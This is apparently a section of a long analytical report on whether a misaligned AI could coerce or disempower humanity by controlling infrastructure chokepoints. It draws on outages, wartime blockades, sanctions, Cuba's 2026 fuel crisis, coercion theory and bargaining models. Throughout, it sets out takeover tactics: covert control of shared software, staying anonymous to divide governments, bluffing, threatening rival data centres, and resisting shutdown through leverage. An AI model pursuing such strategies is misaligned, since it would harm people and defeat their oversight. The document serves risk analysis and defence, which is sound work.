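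The simulation also can't show that the country would be without power for weeks or months. It models power flows, so it can estimate which lines and plants would shut down, but not how long repairs would take, which depends mainly on how many large transformers are lost. The study is reasonable evidence that a few substations matter far more than the rest, but weak evidence that losing nine would disable the country for long.

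### One component behind many systems

Systems can also fail together without the failure spreading from one to the next. This can happen when they share a common-mode dependency, a single component that many apparently independent systems rely on. Suppose the islanders build three landing places, but all three use the same model of pump, which has a software fault. That fault could stop all three at once, so the extra landing places don't protect the islanders from it.

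If each of n systems is out of service for a share q of the time, and a shared component is out for a share c, then

share of time when all are out = c + (1 − c) · qⁿ.

If three independent systems are each down 1% of the time, all three are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If they share a component that is down only 0.1% of the time, this rises to almost nine hours. Adding a fourth system that relies on the same component makes practically no difference, but a buyer comparing the four might not know that they share it.

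Four accidents show how this happens. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows and stopped them from restarting normally. In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, interfered with each other and left the internet address of an important database service blank. In November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, doubled in size and crashed the software that read it. In January 2016, an error made while retiring one GPS satellite caused others to broadcast the wrong time.

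| Accident | Share of systems hit | Recovery | What surprised operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those running Windows | about 10 days for 99% | customers who had chosen to delay new versions still got the update |
| AWS, 2025 | one region out of more than 30, but thousands of companies | about 15 hours | the automatic system couldn't repair the blank entry |
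| Cloudflare, 2025 | an unknown part of the fifth of websites that use it | 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in total | it looked like an attack at first |
| GPS timing, 2016 | about half of the satellites | about 13 hours | an error of 13 millionths of a second disturbed phone networks and digital radio |

The share of systems hit is a poor guide to the harm. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers, but many of those belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many computers by hand. Some repairs required recovery keys stored on other computers that had also crashed.

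The AWS fault in Virginia affected British banks and the UK's tax authority because services elsewhere relied on that region. Customers of those services could hardly have known about this dependency. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, which affected about 28% of the web traffic it handles but lasted only 25 minutes.

Satellite timing is probably the least visible of these dependencies. Mobile networks, power grids and stock exchanges use signals from GPS and similar systems to synchronise their clocks. If the signals stop, local clocks continue on their own but slowly drift apart, which gives them a buffer time:

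buffer time = largest error the network can tolerate / rate of drift.

Some mobile networks need their clocks to be accurate to within 1.5 millionths of a second. Without a satellite signal to correct it, a quartz clock that drifts by one part in ten billion reaches that limit after about four hours. An atomic clock ten times as steady reaches it after about 42 hours. Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, failed for almost a week in July 2019, and few people noticed because their receivers also used GPS. Receivers that use several systems can therefore keep working when one fails, but all the systems send weak signals on similar frequencies, so interference could block several at once in the same area.

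These accidents support the concentration premise better than the network models do. A handful of companies can stop thousands of others within minutes, and many of those affected did not know they shared a component. But every outage ended within days, because the equipment was intact and the companies responsible were working to fix it. If an AI controlled one of these companies' systems, it could try to prevent the repair. The company's engineers could still shut those systems down, and its customers could remove the software, as CrowdStrike's customers did by hand.

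An attacker can also use a shared component to gain access instead of causing an outage. In 2020, hackers tampered with an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers spied on nine American government agencies and about a hundred companies for months before anyone noticed. This is a more worrying precedent than an obvious crash for an AI that wanted to keep control of systems without being noticed. But the hackers read files and messages rather than running the agencies, and they began to lose access once investigators knew what to look for.

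### Cascades that reach the AI

Cascading failures are much more useful to an agent that wants to break systems than to one that wants to control them. Nobody could have chosen exactly which gas wells would stop during the 2021 Texas blackouts. An AI that started a cascade could not easily spare the people it needed, and it might cut off its own data centres. An accidental Cloudflare outage in November 2025 also took down ChatGPT.

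Keeping people deprived through cascading failures would take repeated attacks, because engineers would start restoring service within hours. Suppose each cascade has a 20% chance of cutting the AI's power for longer than its backup lasts. Its chance of getting through ten cascades is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it reduces the risk to 5% per cascade, that chance rises to about 60%. It would also gain less from each cascade as people learned which connections to cut and which components to stop sharing.

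The concentration premise is therefore stronger than it looks for causing a wide outage that lasts hours or days, particularly through shared software. But unless a cascade destroys equipment, it rarely lasts longer than people need to find a workaround. An AI with its own well-protected supply might still use cascades to exhaust repair crews and distract governments while it tried to seize something it could keep control of.

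## Blockades, embargoes and sanctions as tests of coercion

An AI gains little by keeping people deprived unless this changes what they can do or are willing to do. Governments have cut off their enemies' trade, food and fuel for centuries, and the results are evidence of whether deprivation has these effects.

This kind of pressure can weaken a target's capacity, change its policy or make it surrender. Suppose the intruder in the island's harbour withholds diesel. If the islanders no longer have the fuel to attack, it has weakened their capacity. If they agree to stop building boats in return for fuel, it has changed their policy. If they let the intruder run the village council, they have surrendered. The sufficiency premise doesn't require submission, because people too weak to remove the AI are disempowered whether they submit or not. But that weakness would have to be extreme and permanent,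 whereas people may submit while they are still fairly strong.

### Portugal's forts in the Indian Ocean

In 1500 Portugal had little more than a million people, yet for about a century it collected tolls on much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Its fleets seized a few well-placed harbours, including Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. Merchants who wanted to sail safely had to buy a Portuguese pass, the *cartaz*, and pay duty at a Portuguese port. Portugal did not govern Persia, most of India or the Malay states behind these harbours.

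In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) treats Afonso de Albuquerque, the commander who took the harbours, as a precedent for AI takeover. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. The empires he fought were far richer and more populous, and in several battles they had more cannons. His ships and armour were somewhat better than theirs, and he was good at finding local allies. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in software, planning and diplomacy to take over, rather than miraculous technology, with human allies doing much of the fighting. Critics reply that Afonso mostly took trading ports and didn't conquer civilisations, but that makes him a better precedent for takeover through chokepoints.

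Kokotajlo warns that he is no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. He also overstates what Afonso achieved. He says that by 1513 Afonso had completed a plan to hold the strategic ports so that nobody else could trade. But Portugal didn't take Hormuz until 1515, and Afonso's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513. Pepper could still reach Egypt and the Mediterranean through the Red Sea.

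*The Carreira da Índia and the struggle for supremacy* (Teles e Cunha, 2021) compares the pepper Portugal shipped round Africa with Europe's total consumption, which it puts at 28,000–30,000 quintals a year (a quintal was about 51 kilograms).

| Period | Portuguese pepper, quintals a year | Share of Europe's pepper from other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1530–49 | 24,000 | 14–20% |
| 1550–69 | 17,100 | 39–43% |
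| 1570–79 | 19,500 | 30–35% |
| 1580–89 | 20,800 | 26–31% |
| 1590–99 | 9,300 | 67–69% |
| 1610–19 | 8,290 | 70–72% |

Much of the rival pepper came from Aceh, a sultanate in Sumatra that shipped it to the Red Sea and got military help from the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had conquered Egypt in 1517 and, according to AramcoWorld, thereby became responsible for protecting Red Sea shipping from the Portuguese. *A Note on Portuguese Reactions to the Revival of the Red Sea* (Boxer, 1969) cites a 1566 letter in which Portugal's viceroy estimated the Red Sea trade at 20,000–25,000 quintals a year, about twice what Portuguese ships were carrying to Lisbon. Merchants even sold forbidden pepper in Hormuz, where the Portuguese had a fort.

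Historians no longer claim that Portugal closed the ocean to everyone else, but they still disagree about how far the old routes recovered. Some think these routes had overtaken the route round Africa by the 1590s, while others think Portugal remained the main supplier for most of the century. The figures for other suppliers are only estimates, made by subtracting Portuguese shipments from a rough figure for consumption, and perhaps half of the Red Sea pepper never left the Ottoman Empire. By the 1610s the main competitors were Dutch and English companies, which sailed their own ships round Africa.

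Portugal kept Hormuz until 1622 and Malacca until 1641, so a small power can hold a few harbours for a very long time. The harbours brought Portugal revenue and some obedience from merchants at sea, which is a change of policy, but no large state surrendered to it. Portugal also had to let most of the trade continue, because it depended on the duties and bought its pepper from the people it taxed.

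### Germany and Britain under blockade

The Allied blockade of Germany from August 1914 to July 1919 is the usual example of a war won through hunger. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online reports that between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians, or roughly one German in a hundred, died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919* (Cundy, 2015) reports that the British official history put the figure at more than 750,000.

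The blockade may not have caused most of this hunger. Broadberry and Harrison (2026), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War I*, point out that Germany went hungry even though it grew 80% of its own food before the war, while Britain grew only 35%. They attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade, and the rest mainly to a collapse in German farming after the government took too much from the farms for the war. Some German countermeasures worked, such as making nitrogen compounds from air when ships could no longer bring nitrates from Chile. Others did harm. In 1915 officials had millions of pigs slaughtered to save potatoes and grain for people, which also left the country with less fat and manure.

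Historians also disagree about how much the blockade contributed to Germany's defeat. Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, writes that it contributed. A review essay in the Dublin Review of Books goes further, arguing that the blockade was meant to make morale collapse and eventually did. Hunger helped cause the strikes and the revolution of November 1918. But by then the German army was losing in France and Germany's allies were giving up, so it is hard to say what effect hunger would have had by itself.

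The Allies kept up their blockade of Germany after the armistice, while it decided whether to sign the peace treaty. Germany could no longer defend itself, and it signed in June 1919. The pressure had won a very large concession, but the concession didn't last. Germany was openly rearming by 1935 and had conquered France by 1940, so even a defeated and starved country recovered the ability to decide its own future within a generation.

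The economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) how Britain, the country most dependent on trade, had come through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. As a VoxEU column explains, German leaders saw food as an essential good and so believed that sinking enough grain ships would bring Britain down. Olson rejected the idea that any single commodity is essential in this sense. People need food to live, but they don't need imported beef, white bread or as much grassland as they have.

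In the Second World War, British farmers ploughed up millions of acres of pasture to grow wheat and potatoes. The same land then produced far more food because people ate the crops directly. Millers left more of the grain in the flour, and the government rationed scarce food. Food imports fell by about half, but nobody starved. This response depended on a government that could give orders to farmers and a navy that kept some ships coming, so it is an example of resisting a partial blockade. Such adaptations don't always last. Britain dropped the policies that encouraged farming soon after the First World War, and in 1939 it was as exposed to submarines as before.

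### Ball bearings, oil and railways

In 1943, American planners looked for a German product as essential as food had seemed, and chose ball bearings. Almost every machine with a turning shaft uses them, and factories in one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked the town on 17 August and 14 October, and the air force lost 60 bombers on each of those days. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey studied German records and found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production.

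Germany had stocks of bearings and bought more from Sweden. Engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings, and managers moved machinery to other towns. Suppose a country has six months' supply in store and loses 40% of its production. Even if it uses bearings as fast as before, the stock lasts 6 / 0.4 = 15 months, which is plenty of time to repair a factory. Heavy losses also kept the bombers away from Schweinfurt for four months after October. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later claimed that steady attacks on all the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within months. If he was right, the plan failed partly because the attackers couldn't sustain the attacks.

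The attacks on oil, which began in earnest in May 1944, were much more successful. Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal in a small number of large plants. By the survey's figures, these plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Repair crews went back to work after every raid, and the bombers returned. They attacked Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times, and it averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. That autumn the bombers also attacked railways and canals. The number of railway wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, although part of that fall came from losing territory. Coal piled up at the mines while factories and power stations ran out.

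A tank needs its bearings once but burns fuel every day, so fuel stocks run down far sooner. Designers can replace a bearing with a cruder part, but they can't substitute coal for aircraft fuel. Railways are harder still to replace, because nearly every other workaround depends on them. New machinery for a bearing factory, for example, has to arrive by train. The attackers were also in a stronger position by 1944, when they controlled the air over Germany and could return whenever repairs were nearly finished.

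The oil and transport campaign is the best historical support for the idea that attacking a few well-chosen points can disable a large economy. It took thousands of bombers, and it weakened Germany's capacity but did not make the country submit. The government fought on with almost no fuel until Allied and Soviet soldiers had occupied most of the country.

### The Berlin airlift

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where more than two million people lived under American, British and French control. It wanted the Western powers to give up either their plans for a West German state or their part of the city. West Berlin had about 36 days of food and 45 days of coal.

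The Western powers sent supplies by air, which most officials thought could sustain the city only temporarily. The city needed at least 4,500 tons a day, and aircraft brought about 2,200 tons a day in July, enough that its stocks would have lasted roughly twice as long. By September they were bringing slightly more than the minimum, and on one day in April 1949 they brought nearly 13,000 tons. About two-thirds of the cargo was coal. West Berliners also bought food in the surrounding Soviet zone, which the blockade did not fully prevent. When Soviet authorities offered rations to anyone who would register for them in the eastern half of the city, only a few per cent accepted.

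Meanwhile the Western powers stopped their own deliveries to East Germany, which hurt its industry. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 without getting what it wanted.

The Soviet Union could have stopped the Berlin airlift by shooting down the aircraft, but that would have risked war with the only country that had atomic bombs. The airlift therefore shows how well a blockaded city can hold out when the attacker is afraid to close the last route. An AI with a safe base might have less to fear from retaliation. West Berlin also produced little of its own food, and survived because farms and mines elsewhere were untouched.

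### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, which rates them successful in 34% of cases. They give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They call a case a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, so two scores of 3 are enough, even if war or diplomacy also contributed.

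The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 reported successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. Of the other 35, he thought that force had settled 18, that the target never gave in to the demands in eight, that six weren't economic sanctions for political ends, and that three were impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4% of the 115 cases.

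Most of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they can replace force. Pape's question is closer to the chokepoint claim, at least if the AI has no army and must rely on deprivation alone. His standard is strict, however, since a country facing both sanctions and military force may give in because of both.

Sanctions also succeed less often when the demand is larger. In the latest edition, they succeeded about half the time when they aimed at a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, but about three times in ten when they aimed at a change of government.

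A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that never led to sanctions. Leaving out such threats can understate how often coercion works, because targets that give in easily tend to do so before sanctions begin. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and 12 of the remaining 60 give in after it imposes sanctions. Its success rate is 20% if we count only imposed sanctions, but 52% if we also count threats. In TIES, threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions, though the overall success rate depends heavily on whether negotiated settlements count as successes.

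Threats made to get a trade concession are weak evidence about threats made to end a country's independence. None of these datasets includes a case where the target was the whole world.

### Cuba in 2026

Cuba is a current test of how a government responds to losing nearly all its imported fuel. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and stopped Venezuelan oil shipments to the island. Diario Las Américas' *Washington prepara el fin de la revolución cubana* puts those shipments at an average of 75,000 barrels a day over 25 years. At the end of the month President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied oil in Venezuela's place. By May the Cuban government said it had run out of diesel and fuel oil, and by November only one tanker, from Russia, had docked, according to Mint's *The US cut Cuba off from the world's oil*.

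The damage to Cuba's capacity is plain. In July the grid collapsed for the third time this year, leaving 9.6 million people without power, according to South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026). A kidney hospital in Havana that Peralta visited for *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* (2026) performed dozens of transplants during the pandemic but has performed none this year. The agency that patrols Cuba's coast for poachers got 150 litres of petrol for all of October, bdnews24's *As crisis bites, Cuba's endangered sea turtles fend for themselves* (2026) reports.

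The United States has become Cuba's main fuel supplier. It lets American companies sell to private Cuban businesses but not to the state. Mint reports sales of more than 1.6 million barrels up to August, or around 8,000 a day, about a tenth of what Venezuela used to supply on average. This is the nearest modern equivalent of an AI that feeds some people and starves others, but some fuel is still diverted to the state. Two state petrol stations were operating in September, and in October American officials seized $3 million worth of fuel that they said was going to a state company.

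Cuba has legalised private fuel sales and rented out state petrol stations, and it released 51 prisoners in March. According to La Razón's *Cuba en la encrucijada norteamericana* (2026), it has also offered more cooperation against drug trafficking and a wider opening to foreign investment. But talks stalled over the American demand that President Miguel Díaz-Canel leave office, according to a report in The Atlantic summarised in Vasquez's *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (2026). La Razón's columnist thinks the Cuban government is waiting for a more sympathetic Congress. In early December Trump said Cuba was close to collapse and wanted a deal, but he gave no terms, according to Fakti's *Trump*.

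Ordinary Cubans haven't overthrown the government either. Peralta found an uprising less likely than before, because people have less internet access and are busy surviving. A historian he interviewed thinks the policy has strengthened the lesser-known leaders at the top. Peralta's finding gives some support to the sufficiency premise, since it suggests that deprivation can stop people from acting against their rulers. But Cuba's rulers also have police and prisons, and fear of those would keep many people at home even without the crisis. The crisis isn't over, so Cuba may still give way.

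### When pressure has worked

Britain gave in quickly in 1956. After it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to take back the Suez Canal, the pound came under pressure. The United States refused to help until Britain agreed to leave, and Britain announced its withdrawal within a month. The demand was limited, no other country could lend enough dollars, and the cabinet and the public were already divided about the war. Cuba has faced a much larger demand, and its leaders might lose their freedom as well as their offices if they accepted it.

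Cities that nobody can supply sometimes surrender. German armies surrounded Paris in September 1870, and it surrendered in January 1871, when its food was almost gone and the French armies outside had failed to relieve it. Leningrad held out for 872 days from 1941, although at least 800,000 civilians died, most of them from hunger. Some supplies arrived across Lake Ladoga, and a surrender would have gained its people little because Hitler had ordered his generals not to accept one.

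An AI trying to coerce all of humanity would have an advantage that no blockading government has had, which is that its targets would have no outside supplier. American aircraft supplied West Berlin, and Russia and Iran could still trade with China after banks cut them off. But the AI would have this advantage only if it controlled the same inputs everywhere. If it controlled them on only two continents, the other continents could supply those two.

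Humanity is also more divided than any single country. An AI could keep some countries supplied on condition that they didn't help the others, and some governments would probably accept. But it would have to control the supply systems to do this, and fuel or food would leak from the favoured countries to the rest, as it does in Cuba.

The demand is the hardest condition to judge. If the AI asked only that nobody build a rival, many governments might agree, particularly if they were hungry and doubted that they could win, though they would also have to consider whether they could trust it to keep its side of the bargain. Promises made under such pressure may not last. Germany broke most of the promises it made in 1919 within twenty years. The AI would have to keep checking for violations and punishing them forever. If it demanded everything, or if people believed that it meant to kill them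 anyway, they would have as little reason to submit as the people of Leningrad had.

The AI could also make no demands and rely only on deprivation to weaken humanity. History offers little support for that plan. In the two cases where deprivation did most to weaken a great power, Germany in 1918 and in 1945, enemy armies were advancing at the same time. Paris is a better model for an AI without an army, but Paris starved because its farms were outside the siege lines. Humanity as a whole would still have its farms, mines and workshops, and the people who know how to run them. The AI would have to keep people from reconnecting these for as long as it wanted to stay in control.

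## Threats and bargaining when each side holds what the other needs

A misaligned AI laying siege to humanity would depend on the people it was besieging to run its power stations, make its chips and repair its servers. The German army outside Paris did not need anything from the city to survive. Until the AI became self-sufficient, each side could hurt the other by withholding something, and the outcome would depend on which threats each side could carry out and withstand the consequences.

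### Threats to prevent and threats to compel

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), distinguishes deterrence, which uses threats to keep someone from acting, from compellence, which uses them to make someone act or give something up. The intruder in the island's harbour is using deterrence if it warns that it will sink any boat that comes near. It can then wait for years, and the islanders have to decide whether to start a fight. It is using compellence, which is usually harder, if it orders them to hand over their boats and stops the diesel until they do.

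To compel the islanders to cooperate, the intruder has to move first and set a deadline. It must then keep withholding the diesel until they give in, so it needs a punishment that it can bear for as long as they can. Its demand is also less clear than "stay away", because "cooperate" could mean almost anything. The islanders must believe, too, that the intruder won't come back next month for their fishing nets. An intruder that only deters them shows its good faith every day it doesn't shoot, but one that compels them can offer little more than a promise. Handing over the boats is also an obvious act of submission, whereas islanders who are deterred from sailing can say they never meant to.

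By this reasoning, an AI's easiest demand would be that nobody start building a rival. Making people abandon a rival they were already training would be harder because, according to Schelling, stopping something already under way has much in common with compellence. Making them maintain the AI's data centres would be harder still, because the demand would never end and the AI would have to check the work.

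Chokepoints have an advantage over weapons, though. Schelling observes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because it is safer to turn off the water and electricity and wait. A blockade hurts nobody on its first day, so there is no obvious moment to respond with violence. In June 1945, French troops refused to leave part of northern Italy, and President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. That worked because the French army depended completely on American supplies, and the United States didn't depend on the French for its own. Humanity also differs from Schelling's tenants in that it can't move out.

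*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, an idea many soldiers dislike. Somebody has to receive the demand, accept it and get others to obey. If an AI had wrecked governments and telephone networks, there might be nobody left who could deliver what it wanted.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

Evidence on nuclear threats suggests that the power to hurt isn't enough to compel. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017, *Standoffs*) studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which countries demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time and nuclear-armed challengers 20%. After allowing for the military balance, the stakes and other factors, they found no reliable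 difference between the two groups.

They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, since an attack could destroy what is in dispute, such as a city. Using them would also provoke sanctions and hostile alliances, and the country making the demand seldom has enough at stake to accept those consequences.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) criticized an earlier article by Sechser and Fuhrmann, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). He found its results hard to believe because some of its statistical models implied that weaker countries were better at compelling others. He also objected that it left out brinkmanship, in which a country deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. In his own study of a different dataset, countries with more nuclear weapons than their opponents won more crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about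 85% of the crises in that dataset contain no coercive threat, and that it counts wars won by force as successes.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps draw conclusions from the wrong cases, because threats by nuclear-armed countries are rarely nuclear threats. They find only ten nuclear threats since 1945 meant to compel, of which about three succeeded. Usually the target foresaw the danger and stayed in the dispute anyway, so it is already determined to resist. A threat is more likely to work if it shocks the target, as it did Japan in 1945.

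An AI could produce that kind of shock by revealing that it secretly controlled a power grid. It might also avoid some of the weaknesses Sechser and Fuhrmann describe, because it could punish people a little at a time and its own survival might be at stake. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI's threats would succeed, but they show that being able to do enormous harm doesn't reliably get others to obey.

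### A standoff in numbers

Suppose an AI cuts off power and payments, and people respond by withholding the labour, fuel and spare parts that its data centres need. Each month, either side can give in. Winning is worth 100 to each side, and each side loses 10 for every month the standoff lasts. Let a be the number of months the AI can run without human help, and h the number of months people can hold out before hunger forces them to accept its terms.

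If a is 6 and h is 9, and both sides know this, the AI should give in at once. People will certainly hold on through the sixth month, because it costs them 10 and wins them 100. The AI would therefore lose another 10 by fighting through that month, and would lose anyway. Knowing this, it has no reason to fight through the fifth month either, and so on back to the first. If a is 12 instead, the same reasoning makes people give in at once. So

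the AI's threat is credible if a > h, and people's threat is credible if h > a.

In practice, people would have to guess how long the AI could last. Let p be the chance that it can last only six months, and suppose that otherwise it can outlast them. If they hold out for six months and it fails, they gain 100 − 60 = 40. If it is still running, they give in, having lost 60. On average they gain

40p − 60(1 − p) = 100p − 60,

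so holding out is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. At 50% they would surrender to an AI that had an even chance of failing. This makes bluffing attractive to a weak AI. Holding out is worth more, however, if a weak AI might give in before its machines stop.

The size of the demand matters a great deal. If people believe that the AI will kill them once they submit, winning might be worth 1,000 to them, and they should hold out even if p is just above 6%.

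The table shows how the balance changes as the AI needs less human help, if people can always hold out for nine months.

| The AI's position | Months it can run alone | Who gives in if both know the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the public grid and human repair crews | 1 | the AI |
| It has its own power supply and some robots | 8 | the AI, but a small misjudgement could start a long fight |
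| It can also replace most failed parts | 30 | people |
| It is self-sufficient | no limit | people |

People can also improve their position by getting an adequate workaround running within nine months. They could then hold out indefinitely, and even a self-sufficient AI couldn't outlast them. Ukraine has done something like this by rationing electricity and using small generators.

The model treats people as a single player, which makes their position look stronger than it may be. An AI could keep its own workers supplied and cut off everybody else, and h would then depend on how long those workers would strike for strangers. The fewer workers the AI needed, the easier they would be to win over.

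### A reason to act early

If people expect the AI to become self-sufficient, they expect their bargaining position to weaken. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could come within ten years, while Lee thinks it could take fifty. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a shift can lead two sides to fight even though both would prefer a deal, because the side that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping the deal later.

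Suppose control of the world's resources is worth 100 this decade and 100 the next. People have a 70% chance of winning a confrontation with an AI now but only a 20% chance in ten years, and each side loses 30 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now gives people an expected 0.7 × 200 − 30 = 110. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the full 100 for this decade. Next decade, fighting would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10 to them, so they wouldn't fight, and the AI wouldn't need to offer them anything. Waiting therefore brings people at most 100, so they do better to fight now even if the AI offers them everything it can today.

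The AI can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 30 = 30 from a fight now. Both sides would do far better with a deal that gave people 120 and the AI 80 over the two decades, but the AI would have to hand over at least 20 in the second decade, when nobody could force it to.

This gives people a reason to act early, but they may not do so. They would have to notice the shift in power and agree that it was happening, and any losses from acting would come immediately. They might also attack a harmless system. An AI whose own position is weakening has a similar reason to move early. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a system that finds it too risky to design its own successor and may decide to flee instead. The post suggests using kill switches to gain leverage over such a system. A switch that the AI could never disable would also ease the commitment problem,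 because people could rely on having the same power in ten years.

### Options against an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and become an imminent catastrophic threat. He assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers, so people can no longer win concessions by refusing to work for it. He looks only at technical measures that one country might take quickly and that could reach the whole world.

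| Option | What would have to be true | Scale of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | it disables the AI's hardware, hurts the AI more than people, and doesn't provoke nuclear retaliation | 50–100 explosions for the mainland United States, or about 150 for a tenth of the world's land |
| Global internet shutdown | the United States can control the main operators at once, and the AI can't find other routes | over 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, active or planned |
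| Counter-AI | it can compete with the rogue AI, and people can still control it | unknown, because such tools are still speculative |

An electromagnetic pulse used against an AI could knock out people's power grid while many of the AI's servers kept working. Long power lines are exposed to the pulse, but buildings protect the electronics inside. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth.

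Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier than disconnecting cables, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI might not need lookups. Vermeer adds that a shutdown could only contain the AI. People would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

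Counter-AI could mean what Vermeer calls digital vermin, programs that spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or programs that find and delete the rogue AI. These programs could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But the restrictions that kept the programs under human control might also make them too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

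Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. His pessimism therefore applies to the last row of the standoff table, where the AI no longer needs people, and much less to an AI that still depends on a few sites and their staff.

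### Four rehearsals of a robot insurgency

People can't bargain with an AI until they know they are facing one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who acted as senior officials advising the American president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

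In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Players disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about who was responsible. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly ask for that help while preparing to fight China. Players found some measures that made sense in every case,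 such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

The exercise is a structured discussion among experts, and its designers chose the facts that caused the confusion, so it can't show how a real government would behave, but it identifies a plausible way for an AI to gain time. An AI that stays anonymous can't compel anyone, however, because it has made no demand and given no assurance that the attacks will stop. To use its control to make others obey, it would have to reveal itself, and the governments it had divided would then have a common enemy.

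### States that threaten one another's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff between governments that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the others by building a far superior AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly and, if that fails, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Since each country expects this, none makes the attempt. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and argue that the major powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what each country is building.

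Part of this applies to a standoff with an AI. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, so an AI that depends on a few of them is vulnerable. Rival governments might also disable a dangerous system that its owner refused to switch off. But the sabotage is meant to happen before a project succeeds, and the threat is meant for a government that can order its engineers to stop. Once an AI has copied itself to many places, losing one site may do it little harm.

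A misaligned AI could also adopt the policy and threaten to sabotage any data centre where people were training a rival. This would be deterrence, the easier kind of threat, and it wouldn't require the AI to run anything that people use. But the AI would still have to find every serious project, including small ones that use little power. Governments might blame one another for the sabotage, as the players in the RAND exercise might have done.

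Another approach is to make people harder to threaten. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the standoff model, resilience increases h, which helps no matter who the opponent is.

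### Trade instead of threats

According to *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on bargaining, threats usually work best for deterring people from doing something, and promises for getting them to do something. An AI that needs engineers might therefore get more work from them by paying them than by turning off their heating.

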